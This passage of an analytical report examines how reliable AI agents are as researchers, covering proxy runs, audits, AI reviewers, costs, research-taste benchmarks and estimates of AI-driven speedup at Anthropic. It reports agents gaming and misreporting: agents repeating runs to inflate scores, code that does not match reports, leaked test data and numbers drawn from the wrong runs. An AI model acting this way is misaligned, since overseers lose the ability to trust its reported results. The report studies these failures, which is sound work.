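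But a high overall correlation between proxy runs and larger runs can hide ranking errors among close candidates, and a search that has run for a while compares mostly close candidates. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranks seven data selections at 1.5 billion weights and at 7 billion. The two worst stayed at the bottom, but the best two swapped places and the third fell to fifth. A proxy run is therefore better for rejecting bad candidates than for choosing the best one.

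Some results reverse with a small increase in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million weights did better with 36 passes through the same text than with 24. At 80 million weights, 24 passes did better by a substantial 0.139 in loss, probably because larger models memorize repeated text sooner.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, reversed the order of two versions of a dataset without changing the model's size at all. A slightly larger step size was enough. For a step of size η along the training gradient g, the validation loss changes by approximately

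−η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg,

where g_val is the gradient on the validation text and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data matches the validation text. The curvature term can reverse the order, but it becomes negligible when η is tiny. They therefore trained the proxy models with a step size at least 30 times smaller than usual. The ranking of 23 datasets then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking for well-tuned models with 1 billion weights. This works for choosing data. A change to the optimizer or the schedule needs a test at realistic step sizes.

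An optimizer's rank may transfer better than the size of its gain. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports that the optimizer SOAP kept its high rank across several architectures and sizes. SOAP was also among the fastest in the tests by Wen and colleagues, even though its lead over AdamW shrank. The ranking also depends on the amount of training text. Muon was best at ordinary amounts of data per weight, but SOAP and another optimizer overtook it at eight times as much.

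Agents do not always recheck their findings when the scale changes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an agent run about 100 experiments on an image network. Several settings that helped at 5.8 million weights hurt performance at 22 million, and some rejected at the smaller size helped at the larger one. The dataset changed at the same time, so size may not be the only cause. A person had to tell the agent to retune for the new scale. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the model size, dataset and training length with every accepted change, and automatically retesting the most important changes when any of those three differs.

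*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard scale test for architectures. The new design and the baseline train at five amounts of computation, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and a curve fitted to each design's losses shows whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale. The four smaller runs add only 44% to the computation of the largest. Both designs then train with 1 billion weights on 160 billion tokens. The new design can use the baseline's step size and batch size if the two designs are similar, but otherwise needs its own. The fitted curves miss the measured losses by about 0.2%, so a gain of that size could be fitting error. Testing at more sizes also does not guarantee a better decision. When Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets, none of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried beat ranking the datasets at a single size.

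### Searching for earlier work

A method can pass every other check and still have been published before. It is no less useful for that, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can invent, and the older paper may supply a stronger baseline. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment arrived at several published results without looking them up. For example, it found that one attention head worked better than several when attention compares channels instead of positions, which a 2021 paper had already reported. This finding may have come from the agent's experiments or partly from its training data.

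An agent can give an old mechanism a new name, so searching for the name is not enough to establish that a method is new. Simplifying the formula for an ordinary case helps, and doing so revealed that ASI-Evolve's pairwise advantage resembles GRPO's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test of ten automatic novelty checkers, which detected copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims assembled from several earlier papers. Much of what the architecture searches produced was assembled in this way.

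### How often agents' claims survive

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited projects from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that tries to improve published AI models. Of its 188 projects, 92 lacked the data, code or report needed for a check. Among the other 96, the results were:

- 33 reproduced the reported numbers.
- 28 had at least one mismatch between report and code. In 10 the method differed substantially from the description, and in 7 test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning.
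- 25 reproduced their numbers and had no such mismatch.

About a quarter of the projects that could be checked passed both tests. The share of true claims may be higher, because many runs failed for practical reasons. In one project, for example, the file that should have contained the network's weights was a web page. In eight projects, the code reproduced the reported numbers but did not match the report, so rerunning an agent's code is not enough to confirm its explanation.

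Human research also often fails such checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites one study in which researchers could reproduce 26% of 204 papers from the journal *Science*, and another in which one researcher reimplemented 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers from their text. These studies used different standards, so they do not show whether agents are more reliable than people.

Results are worse when agents choose more of the project themselves. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems from several sciences, including machine learning. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. People then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files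 for a number would therefore miss most of these errors, so a reviewer has to find out which run produced it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports no hidden or misrepresented experiments by the agents that attempted two unpublished conference papers. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. In InnovationEval, by contrast, both agents repeated runs to inflate their scores. There are too few cases to tell which behavior is more typical.

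### Whether AI reviewers catch the errors

AI reviewers do little better than chance at detecting errors in automated research if they see only the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested a language model on four kinds of error, and guessing would have been right half the time.

| Error | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
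|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Even with the logs, the reviewer missed a third of the cases of selective reporting and wrongly flagged 27% of the clean ones.

False alarms are a problem for other systems too. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that their auditing system caught 23 of the 28 projects with mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 without. OpenAI's Codex, using the same language model, caught 19 and wrongly flagged 47. Approving every project would have produced more correct verdicts than Codex did, but would have missed every mismatch.

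Adding more AI reviewers helps less than expected, because similar models make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine whose votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. The verdict also depends on which model is judging. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model judge 30 of the papers in their study, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

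An AI system that reruns the experiments provides stronger evidence, but mainly when it succeeds. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that replicated claims from a number of papers but failed on several that its developers were confident were sound. A failed replication by an agent is therefore a reason for a person to look at the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 conference papers that combined agent and human checks. An agent checked 133 tables and figures against the code, the papers' authors could explain or fix problems, and human reviewers decided which concerns to raise, 20 in total.

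## What limits the search: experiment cost, context and choice of experiments

Repeating a run with new seeds, tuning the baseline and testing at a larger size all use computation that could have gone to testing new ideas. Even with plenty of chips, an agent can read only part of a long history, it may choose poor experiments, and the easy improvements eventually run out.

### How many experiments a budget buys

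In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) price a GPU-hour at $2.50. At that price, ten million GPU-hours cost $25 million. The table shows how many runs of different sizes that budget would cover.

| One run | GPU-hours | Cost | Runs for $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of autoresearch | 0.083 | $0.21 | 120 million |
| ASI-Arch candidate with 20 million weights | 5.6 | $14 | 1.8 million |
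| SDPO on science questions | 24 | $60 | 420,000 |
| 1 billion weights, 160 billion tokens | 670 | $1,700 | 15,000 |
| One hundredth of a GPT-6 Astra run | 1.4 million | $3.6 million | 7 |
| A full GPT-6 Astra run | 144 million | $360 million | 0.07 |

The last two rows are rough estimates. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that OpenAI used over 100,000 GPUs for Astra, its largest training run at the time. The estimates assume a 60-day run and count each GPU as an H100.

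A night of 100 autoresearch runs costs about $21, so money hardly limits a search at that scale. Near the frontier, $25 million buys only seven tests, each a hundredth the size of the real run. Detecting a gain as small as the noise between runs takes about 16 runs of each program, so seven tests are too few. Cost is therefore the biggest obstacle for ideas that only help large models, because small runs can't test them.

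Larger runs also give the agent fewer chances to learn from its results. With 100,000 chips, the budget would last 100 hours, enough for 1,200 rounds of five-minute runs but only 16 rounds of six-hour runs like SDPO's. More chips would allow more experiments per round, but not more rounds.

In small experiments, model fees can exceed the cost of GPU time. An average TasteVal run with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $190 in model fees and $100 for 40 GPU-hours. In METR's speedrun test, however, experiments made up most of the cost. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to rent about 380 H100s for the day.

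### The cost of checking improvements

Agents that improve their own notes or programs must also use tokens to check the changes. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many in *The RSI Tax*. They gave agents one series of 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and another of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. After completing some tasks, an agent could use the results to revise its notes, skills or program for later ones. The model's weights stayed fixed.

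Zhang, Li and Wang call the tokens spent on these revisions the RSI tax. Three of the methods tested each revision by rerunning recent tasks with the old and new versions. Simple Reflection with Notes only rewrote a note of at most 2,048 tokens after failures, without testing the new version. The table shows average accuracy and total tokens across two models and both series of tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens, millions | Checking as a share of the RSI tax |
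|---|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 54.5% | 932 | – |
| Simple Reflection with Notes | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

Checking used 74.8% to 93.6% of the tokens spent on self-improvement, or about 48% to 61% of the total when tokens for the tasks themselves are included. The short note matched or beat the three methods that checked their revisions, while using 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

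The accuracy differences are small, and Zhang, Li and Wang used only one order of tasks. In one comparison, the note led Meta-Harness by a single task out of 89. The difference in token use is much clearer, though part of EvoSkill's use comes from the experimental setup. The original method uses a fixed set of test tasks, but here the set kept changing, so EvoSkill had to retest its older versions repeatedly. Token counts also overstate the difference in money, because about 98% of the tokens counted for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, and providers often charge less for repeated input.

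A revision that takes many tokens to produce can still save tokens overall if the agent uses it for long enough. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens to do the terminal tasks, compared with 214 million for the note, which saved 0.34 million per task. Its revisions had used 578 million tokens, so it would take about 1,700 tasks to save that many, but the series had only 89.

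Despite these results, a search for better training code still needs to test its candidates, because a model can ignore bad advice in a note, but a bad optimizer affects every step of training. The search can reduce testing by giving weak candidates only short tests and keeping longer tests for promising ones, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

### When the history no longer fits

A language model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. In *The RSI Tax* the limit was about 262,000 tokens. If each experiment added 3,000 tokens of code, logs and comments, a search with 700 experiments would produce 2.1 million tokens, about eight times that limit. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days.

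The program around the model then has to drop old text or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary such as "larger step size failed" may omit that the run crashed because of an unrelated bug. The agent might then avoid a good idea or repeat an experiment. An agent needs a record of both the result and the experimental conditions to retry a rejected idea after the recipe has changed, as Claude Fable 5 did on the NanoGPT optimizer track.

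How an agent keeps its history can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model on unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a program that also preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. The second method also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. The gain may be smaller in AI research, where experiments are noisy and the rules less exact.

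A useful note separates observations from guesses. The instructions for Simple Reflection with Notes tell the model to do this, to remove unsupported claims, and not to assume it knows why a task failed. Agents can also learn what to write down. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement, describes a method that trains an agent's note-taking based on how much the notes help it on later tasks.

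Parallel agents each have their own context window, so they can work through more material. Hyperspace's 35 agents, for example, shared successful changes instead of full histories. But dividing the work does not always help. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 working alone with a setup in which one copy planned the experiments and another wrote the code. Both setups did about equally well, but the divided one cost nearly twice as much in model fees. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to follow up on random variation in results.

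### From short tasks to long projects

Agents have often been ahead of people early in a task and behind them later. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by agents based on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven machine-learning engineering problems.

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored 4 times as high as people |
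| 8 hours | People were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, including a kernel that ran faster than those of all nine experts who tried the problem. The longer time budgets combined separate attempts and counted only the best result, so 32 hours for people meant the best of four experts with eight hours each. The human lead at 32 hours therefore shows that more attempts helped people more than agents, but not what one person would achieve in 32 hours.

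Newer agents keep improving their solutions for longer. In TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution after 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. METR measures progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

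According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original time horizon measure had doubled every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still improved exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

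According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen, the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which suggests that even work of a few hours is still unreliable. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the agent could not repair a failure, it would succeed only about 2% of the time. The ability to notice and fix mistakes therefore matters more as projects get longer.

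### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests the last two on eight problems, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate agent writes the code and reports the results. This agent is always Opus 4.8, so differences in coding ability between the tested models don't affect the result. Each run has 40 hours of computation on one H100.

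The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight problems, and gave them the same budget and coding agent. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline, so it was usually the best of about three people.

Jaffe and Sherburn give each model a compute multiplier relative to this baseline, measured at the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert finished with a score of 0.8 after 40 GPU-hours and the model reached 0.8 after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

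Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, so models are getting faster at matching an expert's result. Their final scores relative to the experts have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

The experiments were mostly not new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final submissions from the tested models and found no new mechanism in any of them. The experts did not invent any either; 20% of their submissions tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. TasteVal thus mainly rewards the kind of work that agents also did well in the NanoGPT speedrun.

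The best experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. They used their first experiment to measure the noise between runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also often put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely stopped a bad idea early.

Models did worse when they could not see the score. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance.

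If models could predict results, they could skip experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, scaled by how much scores usually changed in that run. Noise alone accounted for at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two figures. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

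More thinking may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no improvement in efficiency.

### TASTE: choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals before anyone carries them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose reviewers were confident.

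Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Other researchers would make the same choice in an estimated 77% of pairs, and random guessing would match in 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score could easily vary by 10 points, so even the best model may not have been much better than chance.

The weak result comes largely from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs from different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question.

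Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Being a better agent therefore does not reliably make a model better at this task, but the differences between models are hard to measure with so few pairs.

Both people and models might have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimates that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and points out that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum, which supports this concern.

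### Why the two tests disagree

TasteVal gives a model repeated feedback, so it can try another idea if the first scores badly and does not need to judge every idea correctly in advance. In TASTE, it has to choose before seeing any results. Performance on TasteVal also dropped when the score was hidden, which suggests that feedback explains much of the difference between the two.

TasteVal measures whether an experiment improved a model, while TASTE measures agreement with researchers. The researchers might be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to check. Carrying out both proposals in a random sample of pairs would show whether the researchers or the models had chosen better. TASTE shows that models do not share experienced researchers' preferences, which is weaker evidence that the models choose badly than experimental results would be.

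Agents can do well in safety research when they get measurable feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods and data to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and starting from human ideas did not help the agents. The improvements carried over to tests not used during development and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

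Public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the agents could test and revise their methods, as in TasteVal, and did not have to decide which safety problems were important. The comparison was also with the researchers' ideas, so it does not show how well the researchers would have done with time to develop them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests choices without such feedback by comparing over 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The proposals matched human work more often in their problems and motivations than in their concrete methods and plans. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. A low match does not prove that the ideas were bad, because an idea can be good even if nobody published it that year. But it suggests that many copies of a model won't cover the same range of ideas as many researchers.

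Choosing better experiments would make each GPU-hour more useful, but agents also need to keep working on a good idea after the first attempts fail, as their trouble with SDPO showed.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn METR's comparison with picking apples into a formula. The agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. Each apple is a possible improvement. If λ is the share within the agent's reach, the share that remains is

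remaining = λ · exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds improvements per unit of money. The first term represents the improvements that both can find, and the second represents those that only people can find.

Suppose half the improvements are within the agent's reach and it finds those ten times as fast as a person would. With λ = 0.5, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10, the formula gives these results for an agent or a person working alone:

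| Budget | Found by the agent | Found by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 86% |

This reproduces the pattern in RE-Bench, where agents led early and people later. It also implies that money should go to agents first and then to people. The switch comes when another dollar finds as much with a person as with the agent, at

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)].

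This is 0.22 in the example. The agent has then found 44% of all improvements, and rerunning it can add at most another 6%. The calibration is rough, because Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' contribution to well-studied problems for March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

In the apple-picking model, each new AI agent brings a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. A stronger agent can find improvements that were too hard for the last one, which brings another jump. Many economic models instead assume that AI makes researchers permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, progress could sustain itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon led to improvements that more than doubled it again in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents'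 ability.

The model leaves out the cost of experiments and the help that agents give people, both of which matter in AI research. It also assumes that the tree never grows, although a new human idea can create many small improvements for an agent to find. Gains also vary much more in size than they would on a smooth curve. Brunborg's n-gram hints, for example, cut the NanoGPT record by 83%.

Running the same agent for much longer from a well-tuned program could test the central claim. If the claim is right, the agent's gains will level off, and a fresh copy starting from the result will add little. The claim would be wrong if the second copy improved the program about as much as the first for the same money, or if the agent stayed cheaper than people at every budget.

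Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record on the optimizer track in one day and 82% in 8.7 days. Existing data do not show whether its progress would level off just above 82% or continue slowly with more time.

Progress across a whole laboratory is an even weaker test. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. But a laboratory keeps releasing stronger agents, and each can find improvements that the last one missed, so overall progress could look smooth even if every agent soon ran out of easy gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

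## How much AI has sped up research inside the leading laboratories

Anthropic has published several figures on how much AI helps its research, and OpenAI has published a few. The largest figures measure the amount of code, which is weak evidence of how quickly the models improve. The table lists Anthropic's figures from least to most informative about the pace of AI progress.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Where the figure comes from |
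|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Company records |
| Share of code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% | September 2026 | Company records |
| Researchers' estimates of their own speedup | 4 times | March 2026 | Poll of 130 employees |
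| Researchers' estimates of their own speedup | About 12 times | October 2026 | Informal polls on Slack |
| Share of research and development led by Claude | 26% | August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| Rate of capability gains, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

Only the last row measures results. It does not show what caused them, so METR also had to work out how much of the faster progress came from AI.

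### Code volume

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. According to Anthropic's June essay, it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May, compared with a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

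Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its October filing to go public, the company reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level and that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. If the factors of 8 and 45 count code in the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. METR estimates capability gains at a factor of about two over a whole year, so most of the extra code did not bring proportionally faster progress.

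Some of that code does work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long, so they did not save the company four years of work.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the eightfold increase implies a lot. If each line is worth as much as before, all the standard economic models Kwa tried give a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. A simple version shows why. Suppose research output is proportional to

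code^(1/3) · other work^(2/3).

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the factor drops to 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the answer depends mostly on how much an extra line of code contributes, which the code counts do not measure.

### What researchers estimate

In Anthropic's March poll, the median respondent on its research teams reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

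*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a stricter interpretation. A fourfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would value AI as much as having its technical employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Redwood considers a speedup that large very unlikely. People can overestimate their speedup by thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. For example, someone who spends half the week coding and now codes ten times as fast finishes the same work in 55% of the time, which is a 1.8-fold speedup.

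Estimates also vary with the wording of the question. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated an increase in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt even these figures. It also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, a regular assessment of the dangers of its models. The survey provided little evidence, METR (2026) found, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

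METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, used an experiment instead of self-reports. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

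This is the best evidence on individual researchers, but it compares two models and doesn't measure work without AI. The total speedup on this task could therefore be much larger than 1.8. The speedup of a whole project is probably smaller, because few parts of a project have a score that a researcher can check within minutes.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Models rated the work, so the estimate depends on what they counted as leading.

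The share covers research as well as code, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster the work went. If Claude's projects were all additions to what people would have done anyway, and were just as valuable, total output would be about 1.35 times (1/0.74) what it would have been without them. The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led minor projects, and larger if Claude also sped up the 74% of the work that people led, as it surely did.

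In one published project, Anthropic's Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

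Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and gave various models the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% shows improvement between models, unless the judge preferred suggestions that resembled its own.

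### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The assessment drew on about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

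Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the models were improving close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, chosen so that the scores roughly fit

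score = σ(a · (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Once a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can take over, as long as enough models have taken both.

METR dated each model to when most Anthropic employees could first use it, then compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

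The interval covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and leaves out the largest uncertainties. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The range is so wide because the index has no natural unit. Scores can show that one model is more capable than another, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the tasks between them are assumed to be. The newest models are also hard to tell apart because they score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

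The estimate also depends on which models are included. With only public models, it was about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz, and a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, a new and larger class of model, could explain the data. The unreleased models that followed kept improving quickly, which favors a lasting change in the rate. Both could have happened. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a higher rate continues, while a jump from a larger model won't repeat until the company makes a similar increase in size.

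When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.4 could be more accurate than 1.9.

### Why the models improved faster

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It had figures for the computation used in each kind of training. Anthropic has increased its training computation every year, so computation could explain the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before.

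METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, not the output of a model. If the pace doubled, the estimate implies that it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused the initial change. The rate changed around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026, and the large increases in code came later. METR therefore thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause by October 2026. dprkay also expects a better model to take a fairly long time to affect research. If so, the effect of early 2026 models would appear mostly in the models of late 2026, and the year's average is a poor measure of the current effect.

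Several other factors could explain part of the speedup. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the company's staff disagreed about how much came from AI. Changes in training methods can also speed up progress on their own. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several capability measures, which coincided with the shift to reasoning models that write out long chains of thought before answering. A measure that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools showed no such acceleration, possibly because recent training had not focused on that setting. The early part of METR's baseline may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

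Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but researchers also need computation for experiments. If AI lets them try more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress = labor^0.55 · experiment computation^0.45.

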